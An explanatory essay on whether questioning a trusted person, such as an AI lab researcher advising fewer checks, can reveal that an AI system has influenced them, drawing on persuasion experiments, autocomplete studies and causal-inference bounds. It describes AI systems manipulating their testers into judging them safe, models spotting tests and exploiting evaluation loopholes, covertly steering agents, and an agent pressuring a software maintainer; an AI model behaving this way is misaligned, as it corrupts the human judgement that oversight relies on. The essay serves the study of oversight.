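# Can questioning show whether a trusted person has been influenced by an AI?

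## The question and the people it concerns

An AI system that answers questions, drafts documents and argues a point can change what its users think, which is often why they use it. Other people have reason to worry when the user is a trusted person, meaning someone whose judgement or access they rely on without checking each decision, such as a laboratory researcher, a government official or an auditor. A trusted person may work with a system for months and then give important advice, sometimes about that same system. Those who receive the advice can question the person to try to find out whether it is still sound. Research on persuasion, lie detection, security vetting and AI safety all bears on how reliable the answers are.

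An ordinary hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A researcher at an AI company works with a new system every day for six months. She tests it, discusses the results with it and has it draft parts of her analyses. Her managers then ask whether the system can operate with fewer human checks, and she advises that it can. Before they act on her advice, a small review panel interviews her. One member asks whether the system has changed her judgement. She thinks about it and says no. She seems sincere, her record is good, and nobody on the panel has a particular reason to doubt her, so the panel records that the system has not influenced her.

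The researcher told the panel what she found when she examined her own mind. The panel went beyond her report and recorded a causal claim, that six months with the system had made no difference to her advice.

### What counts as influence

Influence is a difference that exposure to an AI made to what a person believes, wants or decides, compared with what would have happened without the exposure. Exposure is contact with an AI's output, directly or through other people, whether or not the person knows about it. If a colleague hands the researcher a memo that the system wrote, she has been exposed to the system even if she thinks the colleague wrote it.

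The definition of influence compares the researcher with how she would be if she had spent the same six months without the system, and nobody can interview that version of her. The definition also covers much that no one would object to. Suppose that in the second month the system pointed out that her test script counted some failures twice. She checked, found that it was right, and lowered her estimate of how often the system fails. This is influence, because exposure changed her belief, and the panel should be glad of it. Anyone who has found such a tool useful has learned something from it, so her "no" is almost certainly false if taken literally, and the panel would have little reason to care.

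Presumably she was answering a narrower question about manipulation. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading a person or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them good reasons. A system can manipulate someone without intending to. If its summaries described the successful tests in detail and skipped the others, they could mislead her without containing a false sentence. Other cases are harder to classify. Perhaps its reports were right so often that she stopped opening the underlying logs. It is not obvious that anyone misled her in that case, since trusting a reliable source is reasonable up to a point, but the panel would want to know that she had stopped checking.

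The panel is therefore concerned with influence that makes her advice less reliable. A workable test is whether a competent person who had not worked with the system would accept her reasons after checking them. Even manipulation towards a correct conclusion is a concern, because the same method could lead her to a wrong one next time. But this narrower question is harder for her to answer. She can probably remember that she changed her mind about the failure rate. To say whether she changed it for good reasons, she has to rely on the judgement that is in doubt, and people who have been misled usually think their reasons are good.

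The panel's task is also difficult because it is holding a screening interview, which is meant to sort people into cleared and not cleared without a specific known event to investigate. By contrast, a detective questioning a burglary suspect knows that a burglary took place and can ask about details that only the burglar would know. There may have been no single conversation that changed the researcher's view, in which case she would have nothing to confess or hide.

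### Four people who could be sitting in the chair

The panel sees one woman giving one answer. Several different histories could lie behind an answer in such an interview.

| What exposure did to her judgement | What she believes about it | What she says |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | That nothing happened | "No", and she is right |
| Changed it | That it changed | "No", and she is lying |
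| Changed it | That nothing happened | "No", and she is sincere but wrong |
| Nothing that matters | That it changed | "Yes", and she is sincere but wrong |

The table does not include a researcher who knows that the system has influenced her and says so, because the panel has nothing to detect and only has to decide what to do with her advice.

The liar may fear for her job or be embarrassed. She may also have come to agree with what the system persuaded her of and want to see it done. A lie detector, whether a machine or a skilled interviewer, looks for signs that a person is saying something she believes to be false. Only the liar in the table is doing that. The sincerely mistaken researcher's "no" is a sincere denial, one that the speaker believes whether or not it is true. The truthful researcher believes her "no" too, so even a flawless lie detector would clear them both. Yet the mistaken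 researcher and the liar pose the same danger to the panel. Both are cases of hidden influence, which is influence that a person does not report because she is unaware of it or is concealing it.

A false "yes" is easy to overlook. The researcher might read about AI manipulation, go back through six months of transcripts, and find the system agreeable and flattering in many places. She might then conclude that it must have influenced her and withdraw sound advice. If the panel treats her admission as proof, it loses a good judge and perhaps a correct decision.

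### The judge as a measuring instrument

The researcher's answer also matters to alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, because developers have no instrument for measuring whether a system's work is good and rely on people's judgment instead. In one common training method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer the raters will prefer, and the developers adjust the system until its answers score well on that prediction. After training, people again judge the system when they decide whether it is fit for release.

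A system judged by people can score better by doing better work or by making its judges easier to please, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. This makes an influenced judge worse than a merely fallible one. When raters make unrelated mistakes, adding more raters helps because the mistakes tend to cancel out. When one system has influenced all the raters in the same direction, the average shifts too, and their agreement looks like evidence that they are right.

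Automated tests reduce the reliance on human judges, but perhaps less than one would hope. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. More depends on people like the researcher when such tests can't settle a question.

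Some of this worry predates current chatbots. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) considered how to test an artificial general intelligence (a system comparable to humans at most cognitive tasks) behind barriers that stop it from escaping or tampering with the tests. They expected an unsafe system to have a motive to manipulate researchers into thinking it was safe. They also noted that a system needs information about people's preferences to learn what they value, and that the same information is useful for manipulating them.

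They thought human error would be easier to manage with a confined AI than in the settings most security research covers, which involve laypeople or staff scattered across a large company. Only a handful of people need to deal directly with a confined AI, so an organisation could screen and train them carefully. But they warned that these people "could be exposed to extremely clever trickery". They added that informal studies, including role-played attempts to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing an AI, suggested that the human side would be difficult, and that nobody had yet explored countermeasures.

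*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* suggests screening people before they have contact with the system. This can address some of the dangers it lists, such as an employee who deliberately releases the system for ideological reasons. But the AI could still trick people who have passed the screening. The first screening would show a laboratory what its researcher was like on the day she started, while the panel in the running case needs to know what she is like six months later. The paper contains no procedure for that second check.

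### From a sealed laboratory to the cabinet room

Babcock and colleagues could at least assume that few people would be involved. Today at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that 1.5 million workers in the United States defence department use GenAI.mil, the department's platform for such tools. These systems are not the confined superhuman intelligence described in the containment literature, and using one does not prove that it has influenced anybody. But the researcher's situation, in which a person with responsibility talks matters over with a machine and then decides, has become ordinary.

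Some very senior officials say they consult AI tools. Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he used them "quite often", if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that his questions included what others had done and whether "we" should think the complete opposite. Maj. Gen. William Taylor, acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, said that "Chat and I are really close lately" in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*. He said he was working on how he makes decisions that affect his organisation and its readiness. His headquarters later clarified what he had meant, and the remark is weak evidence of what he did with the answers.

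Others avoid chatbots at work. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used them for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025, according to a freedom-of-information reply described in Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). But their government uses a range of AI tools to support the work they direct. A minister who avoids chatbots can therefore still be exposed to AI, for example by reading a briefing without knowing which parts of it an AI wrote.

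A public exchange in South Korea came close to the panel's interview. On 21 October 2026, President Lee Jae Myung posted answers from Google's chatbot Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini" to rebut critics who objected to the heads of investigative agencies attending Cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians put their own questions to Gemini and got answers that favoured their side (The Korea Times, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, 2026). Lee's office denied that he was leaning on AI to govern. His spokesman said Lee had not newly found the argument through AI, because he had stated it openly at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October (Segye Ilbo, *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐”*).

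That is a better answer than the researcher gave, because others can check it. If Lee consulted Gemini only after 13 October, the consultation cannot have produced his view, though it may have hardened it. The date also doesn't rule out earlier exposure. Before taking office, Lee had said that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a chatbot gave him his position on the Cabinet, but the earlier statement of his view only partly supports the denial.

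Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Donald Trump on 28 October 2026 to ask whether he had been seeking advice from Grok, the chatbot associated with Elon Musk. They also demanded that the White House preserve the prompts and replies, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*. The letter followed reporting that Trump had asked Grok in December 2025 how Venezuelans might respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, whom US forces seized the following month. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Complete transcripts would show what Trump asked and what he read, but not whether he would have given the same order without the chatbot.

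### What the panel's verdict rests on

Back in the laboratory, the panel has a sincere-sounding "no" and an entry in its file that the system has not influenced the researcher. To get from one to the other it has relied on a chain of steps, most of them unspoken. A break in the chain would not show that the system had influenced her. The entry might still be true, but the interview would no longer be a good reason to believe it. The steps are these:

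1. The researcher knows what exposure she has had, including output that reached her through colleagues.
2. She can tell what this exposure did to her judgement, and whether it worked through good reasons.
3. She and the panel mean the same thing by "changed your judgement".
4. She says what she believes.
5. The panel reads her answer correctly.
6. The questioning does not itself alter what she believes or remembers.
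7. The method makes few enough errors, given how many of the people it screens are in fact influenced, for a clearance to carry information.
8. Neither she nor the system has learned enough about the test to prepare for it.

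## How far an AI can move a person, and what that says about one individual

Experiments published since 2025 make it hard to believe that conversations with an AI hardly ever change anyone's mind, so the panel can't rely on that assumption to keep its entry in the file without much of an interview. In most of them, the experimenters randomly assigned people either to talk to a persuasive AI or to have a neutral conversation or none, and then compared the groups' opinions. Random assignment tends to make the groups alike in other respects, so the difference in opinion afterwards estimates the AI's average influence on the people who talked to it.

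### Short conversations about politics

In late summer 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 US citizens for a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. Participants rated their support for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris and explained their preference in writing. Each then chatted for about six minutes with a language model that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

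People moved further after talking to a chatbot that supported the other side than after talking to one that supported their own, which moved them only slightly. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Smithsonian Magazine puts the shift of Harris voters towards Trump at a little over two points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* has the two US figures the other way round, but the larger shift is about four points either way.

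Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). In Massachusetts, they tested the chatbots on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the effect again reached double digits. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these results with a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

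That comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' effect, because a person's support for a candidate can rise without changing their vote. Someone whose support rises from 10 to 20 out of 100 will probably still vote for the other candidate. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that about one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. A month later, about a third of the original shift remained among the US participants.

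A much larger companion study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points more than in a control group. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the shift to 10.6 points. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

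The researchers also looked for what made some models more persuasive than others. Giving a model information about the individual participant added less than half a point on average. The number of checkable claims mattered more, and across the different persuasion strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Science News reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when it was instructed to favour facts over stories or moral appeals.

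This makes it harder for the panel to tell learning from manipulation. A person who changes her mind after hearing 25 pieces of evidence appears to have acted reasonably, but if ten of them are false and she checked none, a competent colleague who did check might not accept her reasons.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

A ten-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how far a skilled human persuader could move someone in the same time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text message for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

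For the human persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament to find the most persuasive of 1,154 crowd workers, and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired professional canvassers, whose job is to win support or donations from strangers. The median canvasser had already had about 10,000 such conversations.

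| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters had two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see its instructions, reread their own conversations and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

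Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed worked better. The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI without limits produced nearly 300 words in under a second. With the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. So its advantage seems to have come mostly from volume, and less from any special insight into the person. The laboratory's researcher has been reading output of that volume for six months, but she has also been free to stop and check it, which people in a 14-minute chat mostly are not.

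Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Participants were deciding what to do with real money rather than choosing a number on a scale, though the sum was tiny.

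Most of the change in opinion did not last. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also found no remaining effect on donations. But the AI's small remaining effect on opinion counts against the objection that participants in studies like these only say what they think the experimenters want to hear, because they would have little reason to keep doing so months later.

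The fading of an AI's influence is less reassuring for the panel than it looks. A voter whose opinion drifts back before election day votes much as she would have done anyway. But if a researcher recommends fewer checks in the week when her confidence is highest, her managers may act on the recommendation, and the checks do not return when her confidence fades. If the panel interviewed her ten months later, it might find her judgement sound and wrongly conclude that it had been sound when she gave the advice.

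### An adviser with a hidden aim

The chatbots in the political experiments argued openly for a side, but the panel has more reason to fear a system that seems to be helping. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of system with 233 participants, who role-played making a purchase or handling an emotional difficulty. In one scenario, the person wanted a fitness tracker, and one of the four options was plainly the best fit. The others included a product that probably did not exist and a cheap device whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget.

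Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated them again. One group had a neutral agent that was instructed to act in the user's interest. A second group had an agent that was secretly instructed to steer them towards a particular harmful option. A third group had an agent with the same secret instructions and a list of established psychological tactics. All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had a summary of the participant's personality.

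In the emotional scenarios, 42% of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the manipulative agent, compared with 13% after the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the figure for the manipulative agent was a little over 60%. The paper gives two figures for the neutral agent in those scenarios, 36% in its abstract and 28% in its results, but the gap is wide with either. An agent given only a hidden aim shifted people's choices about as often as one also given a list of psychological tactics.

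Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. The researchers did not ask directly about ulterior motives, but some participants raised the subject in their comments. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who had the plain manipulative agent raised it, as did 29% of those whose agent also had the list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten did. These figures probably understate how many people had suspicions, because some may not have mentioned theirs.

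The study's design helps explain why these effects are far larger than those in the political studies. The products had no brand names, the participants had no money at stake, the person with the problem was imaginary, and nobody had a long-held opinion about which of four invented fitness trackers to buy. Sabour and colleagues also acknowledge that people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. Their results are better evidence that people can miss a hidden aim than evidence of how often an AI would sway a decision someone cared about.

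### Reasons to doubt the persuaders

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still think the panel has little to worry about. The largest political effects were on issues about which many people have weak opinions. Opinion on an unfamiliar ballot measure moved by double digits, while opinion on a presidential race that Americans had been hearing about for months moved by about four points at most. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid survey. Outside a survey, they could have closed the window, and other people would have been telling them the opposite. Vargiu and Nai also doubt whether the effects would persist in real campaigns.

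A trusted person also differs from the average participant in ways that should make her harder to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that her work suggests people who are more familiar with AI models are less susceptible to them. A researcher who tests such systems for a living should know more about the issue and be more familiar with AI than most participants, at least when the subject is the system she tests.

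The economist Bryan Caplan goes further and claims that words do not have such power. If he is right, a person who seems to have been talked into something was mostly willing already. Some attempts at persuasion do fail. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a case in which an AI agent pressed a software maintainer, who refused.

Caplan's claim is too strong as a general claim about words, since text on a screen moved thousands of randomly assigned people further than neutral text did. The experiments are more consistent with a narrower claim, that words seldom move a knowledgeable person far on a question where she has something to lose. None of the studies tested this directly, because participants had at most a pound at stake and no study recruited them for their expertise in the subject.

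But an AI does not have to change a person's views much to influence a decision. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, grants that such an AI probably could not convince people that one plus one is three, but doubts that it would need to. It might tell an official that a longtime adviser is secretly working against him, and offer evidence. In the laboratory's case, an even smaller change could be enough. Suppose the managers will drop some checks if the researcher puts the system's failure rate below 2%. Without the system's help she would have said 2.2%, and with it she says 1.8%. She would be right to say that her general outlook had not changed.

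The experiments measured the effect of minutes of exposure, and the researcher has had six months, but her case can't be estimated by multiplying the short-term effect. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or add to it, or she might learn from them where the system tends to go wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, list this among the things that future work should test. Their results also don't cover an assistant that never argues and only suggests slanted wording while she drafts. The measurements make it reasonable to take seriously the possibility of influence on a person like her, but they don't provide a figure for it.

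### The comparison nobody can make

Suppose a perfect trial, with hundreds of laboratory researchers, six months of exposure and a real decision at the end, found that an AI system raised confidence in its own safety by four points on average. The panel would still not know how the system had affected the woman it was questioning.

An average shift of four points in the trial could come from very different patterns. Everyone might have moved by four points. One researcher in ten might have moved by 40 and the rest not at all, in which case most researchers could truthfully say that the system had not influenced them. Or half might have moved up by 20 points while the other half, perhaps put off by the system's eagerness, moved down by 12.

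A randomized trial cannot show whether the system influenced a particular researcher, because nobody can observe the same researcher both with the system and without it. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. Random assignment gets around it for groups, because the people who were not exposed show, on average, what the exposed people would have been like without the system, but no single colleague can show what the researcher would have been like.

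Measuring her views before and after does not solve the problem either. She might have been sceptical of the system six months ago and trust it now, but since then she has also run hundreds of tests, read other people's results and talked to colleagues, any of which could have changed her mind. The political experiments also asked for opinions before and after, and still needed a control group to show how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

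### What a trial can and cannot imply about one view

A group comparison puts some limits on the individual case. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) derives those limits for a yes-or-no exposure and a yes-or-no outcome, such as working with the system and favouring fewer checks. The limits apply to the probability of necessity, which is the share of people with both the exposure and the outcome who would not have shown the outcome without the exposure. For the panel, this is the chance that the system made the difference, given only that the researcher used it and now holds the view.

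Let q1 be the share of people who hold the view with exposure, and q0 the share who hold it without. If chance decided who was exposed, the probability of necessity is

- at least (q1 − q0) / q1, or zero if that is negative
- at most (1 − q0) / q1, or one if that is greater than one.

For example, half of the unexposed people might favour fewer checks (q0 = 0.50), compared with 60% of the exposed people (q1 = 0.60). The probability that an exposed person who favours fewer checks owes that view to the system would then be between 0.10 / 0.60, about 17%, and 0.50 / 0.60, about 83%.

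The range is so wide because a trial gives only two totals: how many people hold the view after exposure to the system, and how many hold it without exposure. Each total mixes people of four kinds: those who would hold the view either way, those who would reject it either way, those who would hold it only if exposed (the system persuades them), and those who would hold it only if not exposed (the system repels them). Two quite different populations of 100 people can therefore produce the same trial result.

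| | Nobody repelled | As many repelled as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the view either way | 50 | 10 |
| Persuaded by exposure | 10 | 50 |
| Repelled by exposure | 0 | 40 |
| Reject the view either way | 40 | 0 |
| **Hold it with exposure** | **60** | **60** |
| **Hold it without exposure** | **50** | **50** |
| Share of exposed holders whom exposure persuaded | 10 of 60 (17%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

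People who would hold the view either way count in both totals. The total with exposure also includes the persuaded, while the total without exposure also includes the repelled. Subtracting the second total from the first therefore gives the number persuaded minus the number repelled, which is ten. There could be anywhere from ten persuaded and none repelled to 50 persuaded and 40 repelled. No more than 50 can have been persuaded, because only 50 people would have rejected the view without exposure.

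If the system never repels anyone, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, only the left-hand column is possible and the share is exactly the lower limit, 17%. That assumption may fail here, even though a persuasive system presumably pushes people mostly in one direction. Some participants in the manipulation experiment noticed that the agent seemed to have a goal, and a person who notices that may well move the other way. If the system repels only five people in 100, it must have persuaded 15, and the share rises to 25%.

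A bigger trial would not narrow the range. More participants would give more precise estimates of q0 and q1, but Tian and Pearl prove that tightening their limits requires further information or stronger assumptions. With a million participants and the same percentages, the answer could still be anywhere between 17% and 83%.

Sometimes the range is narrow enough to be useful. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, 42.3% of choices shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative agent and 12.8% with the neutral one. From these shares, the formula gives a probability of at least about 70% that someone who shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative agent would not have done so with the neutral one, if we know nothing else about him and leave aside sampling error. This lower limit is high because harmful shifts were uncommon without manipulation.

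Many of the opinions that would worry a panel are ones that sensible people hold anyway. Courts in the United States have often looked for a doubling of risk before they accept that an exposure probably caused a particular person's illness. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious, because whenever the risk more than doubles, the lower limit on the probability that the exposure was the cause is above 50%. But suppose half of all researchers would favour fewer checks without any exposure to the system. Even if every exposed researcher came to favour fewer checks, that share would only double, and the lower limit would be 50%.

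### Knowing more about the person

The limits are narrower when the panel can compare the researcher with people who resemble her. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives such limits using participants' measured characteristics. An invented example shows how much this can help.

Suppose that half of the researchers in a trial opposed fewer checks at the start and half were in favour. Among the original opponents, 10% end up in favour without the system and 30% with it. Among the original supporters, 90% remain in favour in either case. Overall, 50% favour fewer checks without the system and 60% with it, as before. But for an original opponent who now supports the change, the chance that the system made the difference is at least 67% and may be 100%. For an original supporter who still supports it, the chance is at most 11%. The overall figures don't distinguish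 these two people, so the panel needs to know which one it is interviewing. This is one reason to want a recorded baseline (a person's views written down before exposure).

Some evidence supports the division into opponents and supporters, since the chatbots in the US election study moved opponents of their candidate much more than they moved supporters. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even an incomplete account of which factors affect which others can also tighten the limits by ruling out some possibilities. The researcher can use the system a little or a lot, and can favour removing one check or all of them, so her exposure and outcome are not just yes or no. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove a single formula for the limits when exposures and outcomes have any number of distinct levels.

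Every refinement needs data, though, and the more closely a group resembles the researcher, the smaller it gets. Few laboratories have enough people for even one arm of a trial if everyone in it must have started out sceptical, tested the same system and spent six months on it.

### People who choose their exposure

In a working laboratory, the people who use the system are hardly ever chosen at random, although the discussion so far has assumed they are. People volunteer for a project or a manager picks them, and those who spend all day with an AI may already have thought well of it. If 60% of the heavy users and 50% of their colleagues favour fewer checks, the difference might have existed before anyone used the system.

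Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show that choice can also mislead in the other direction. Mr. A chose to take a drug and died, and the court must decide whether the drug killed him. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people who received the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not. On those figures alone, and assuming the drug never saves anyone, the chance that it caused a particular user's death is 2 in 16, or 12.5%.

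Then the court looks at what happened to people who chose for themselves. Of 1,000 who took the drug, two died. Of 1,000 who avoided it, 28 died. These figures count against the manufacturer, even though fewer users died. The trial shows that if nobody took the drug, 14 people in every 1,000 would die, or 28 of these 2,000. The 28 deaths among people who avoided the drug account for all of those, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug must therefore have killed both users who died, including Mr. A, which raises the probability that it caused his death from 12.5% to 100%.

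Tian and Pearl say they contrived these numbers, and real data would rarely be so tidy. The example matters to the panel because Mr. A's choice was itself evidence about him. A trial on people in general gave the wrong answer for a person who had sought out the exposure, and correcting it required records of what such people do when left alone. Without an assumption about how people came to be exposed, the probability of necessity could have been anything from 0 to 100% given only the trial or only the records, but combining the two narrowed that range.

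No one has run a trial of the system on people like the researcher, and the panel has records of only a handful of colleagues, some of whom have read memos that the system wrote. To apply the formula, the panel would have to guess both q0 and q1.

Even good values for both would give the panel only part of what it wants to know, because the probability of necessity does not distinguish good reasons from bad ones. If the researcher's advice depends on the system's correction to her test script, the probability that the system made the difference is close to 100%, but the panel has no reason to object.

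## Why an influenced person can sincerely deny it

The panel has no formula to apply, so it asks the researcher, since she was there for all six months and nobody else can examine her mind. Even if the panel knew she was honest, her "no" would be only as reliable as her knowledge of what shaped her judgement. Experimenters can test that kind of knowledge when they control the AI, because they know which way it was pushing.

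### A writing assistant with an opinion

Some of the clearest tests use writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence, like email autocomplete. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to either favour or criticise social media. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

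The researchers also asked participants about the assistant. Of those whose opinion it had contradicted, 30% noticed that its suggestions were lopsided, compared with only 10% of those it had agreed with. About 20% of the people it contradicted thought it had inspired or changed their argument, as did 34% of those it agreed with.

The laboratory's researcher would therefore find it hardest to catch an assistant whose bias matched her own. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that participants in experiments with flattering chatbots often called the chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the chatbots merely echoed the participants' own views.

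Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, then led a larger study with Jakesch and others, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in all. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from a model programmed to favour the tests, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help.

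People given the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a 1-to-5 scale, than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions does not seem to explain the whole change. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. This last comparison is less reliable, because those people chose to refuse the suggestions and may already have differed from the control group.

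Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers asked its 1,097 participants for their opinions. Each participant then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal and typed "In my view". The assistant offered to finish the sentence with a claim that it should be, because it violates the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants with an assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position, while those who wrote alone did not move.

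Roughly three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments, according to Dolan. They had no obvious reason to lie, since nobody was going to take away their job or overrule their advice, and many of these denials were presumably sincere.

The study measured opinions soon after the writing, so it does not show whether the effect fades, as the effects of persuasive conversations mostly did, or builds up with repeated use. It also did not identify the cause, but Williams-Ceci mentioned three possibilities to Dolan. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, they may read their own essay and infer what they must think, or the arguments they have just used may come to mind more easily. All three would be hard for the writer to notice, because she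 would experience the result as her own opinion, supported by reasons she remembers putting into words.

### Feeling in control of the text

One way to guard against an assistant's influence is to read each suggestion and accept only the good ones. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they try this. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, they interviewed each participant while playing back a recording of the session, which they could pause when a suggestion appeared to ask what the participant had been thinking.

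Most participants described the same routine. They paused to think, a sentence appeared within a second or two, and they switched from thinking about what to write to judging whether they agreed with it. They often kept the sentence if they agreed, or if it at least didn't contradict their views, and then adapted the wording or added an example from their own lives. They felt in charge throughout because they could always delete what they had accepted.

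They did have that power, but only over the suggestions they saw, which the assistant determined. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not otherwise have thought of misinformation and hate speech. A person can confirm that every sentence is true and still produce a one-sided essay.

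Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Essays tended to cover the topics the assistant raised, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly, so the assistant also affected what people wrote in their own words. Some people who rejected a suggestion went on to argue against it, and so still wrote about a subject the assistant had picked.

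One of the 19 gave the kind of answer that the panel heard. Asked whether the assistant had influenced their writing, this participant did not think so, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". But they had accepted two of its sentences, which they found a little generic, and said these prompted them to explain from personal experience why the sentences were true. Their reason for denying influence was a poor one, because a person can reject some suggestions and still follow others. This doesn't show that the assistant changed their opinion of social media, though, since the accepted sentences were similar to what they already had in mind.

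The laboratory's researcher could make a similar mistake about her reports. If the system drafts a list of possible failures, she can investigate each one independently and still never think of a failure that the list left out.

### Working out one's own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe why they hold a view. Instead they work out a plausible cause, and this feels like observing the real one. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts that shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason. They cited differences in quality that did not exist.

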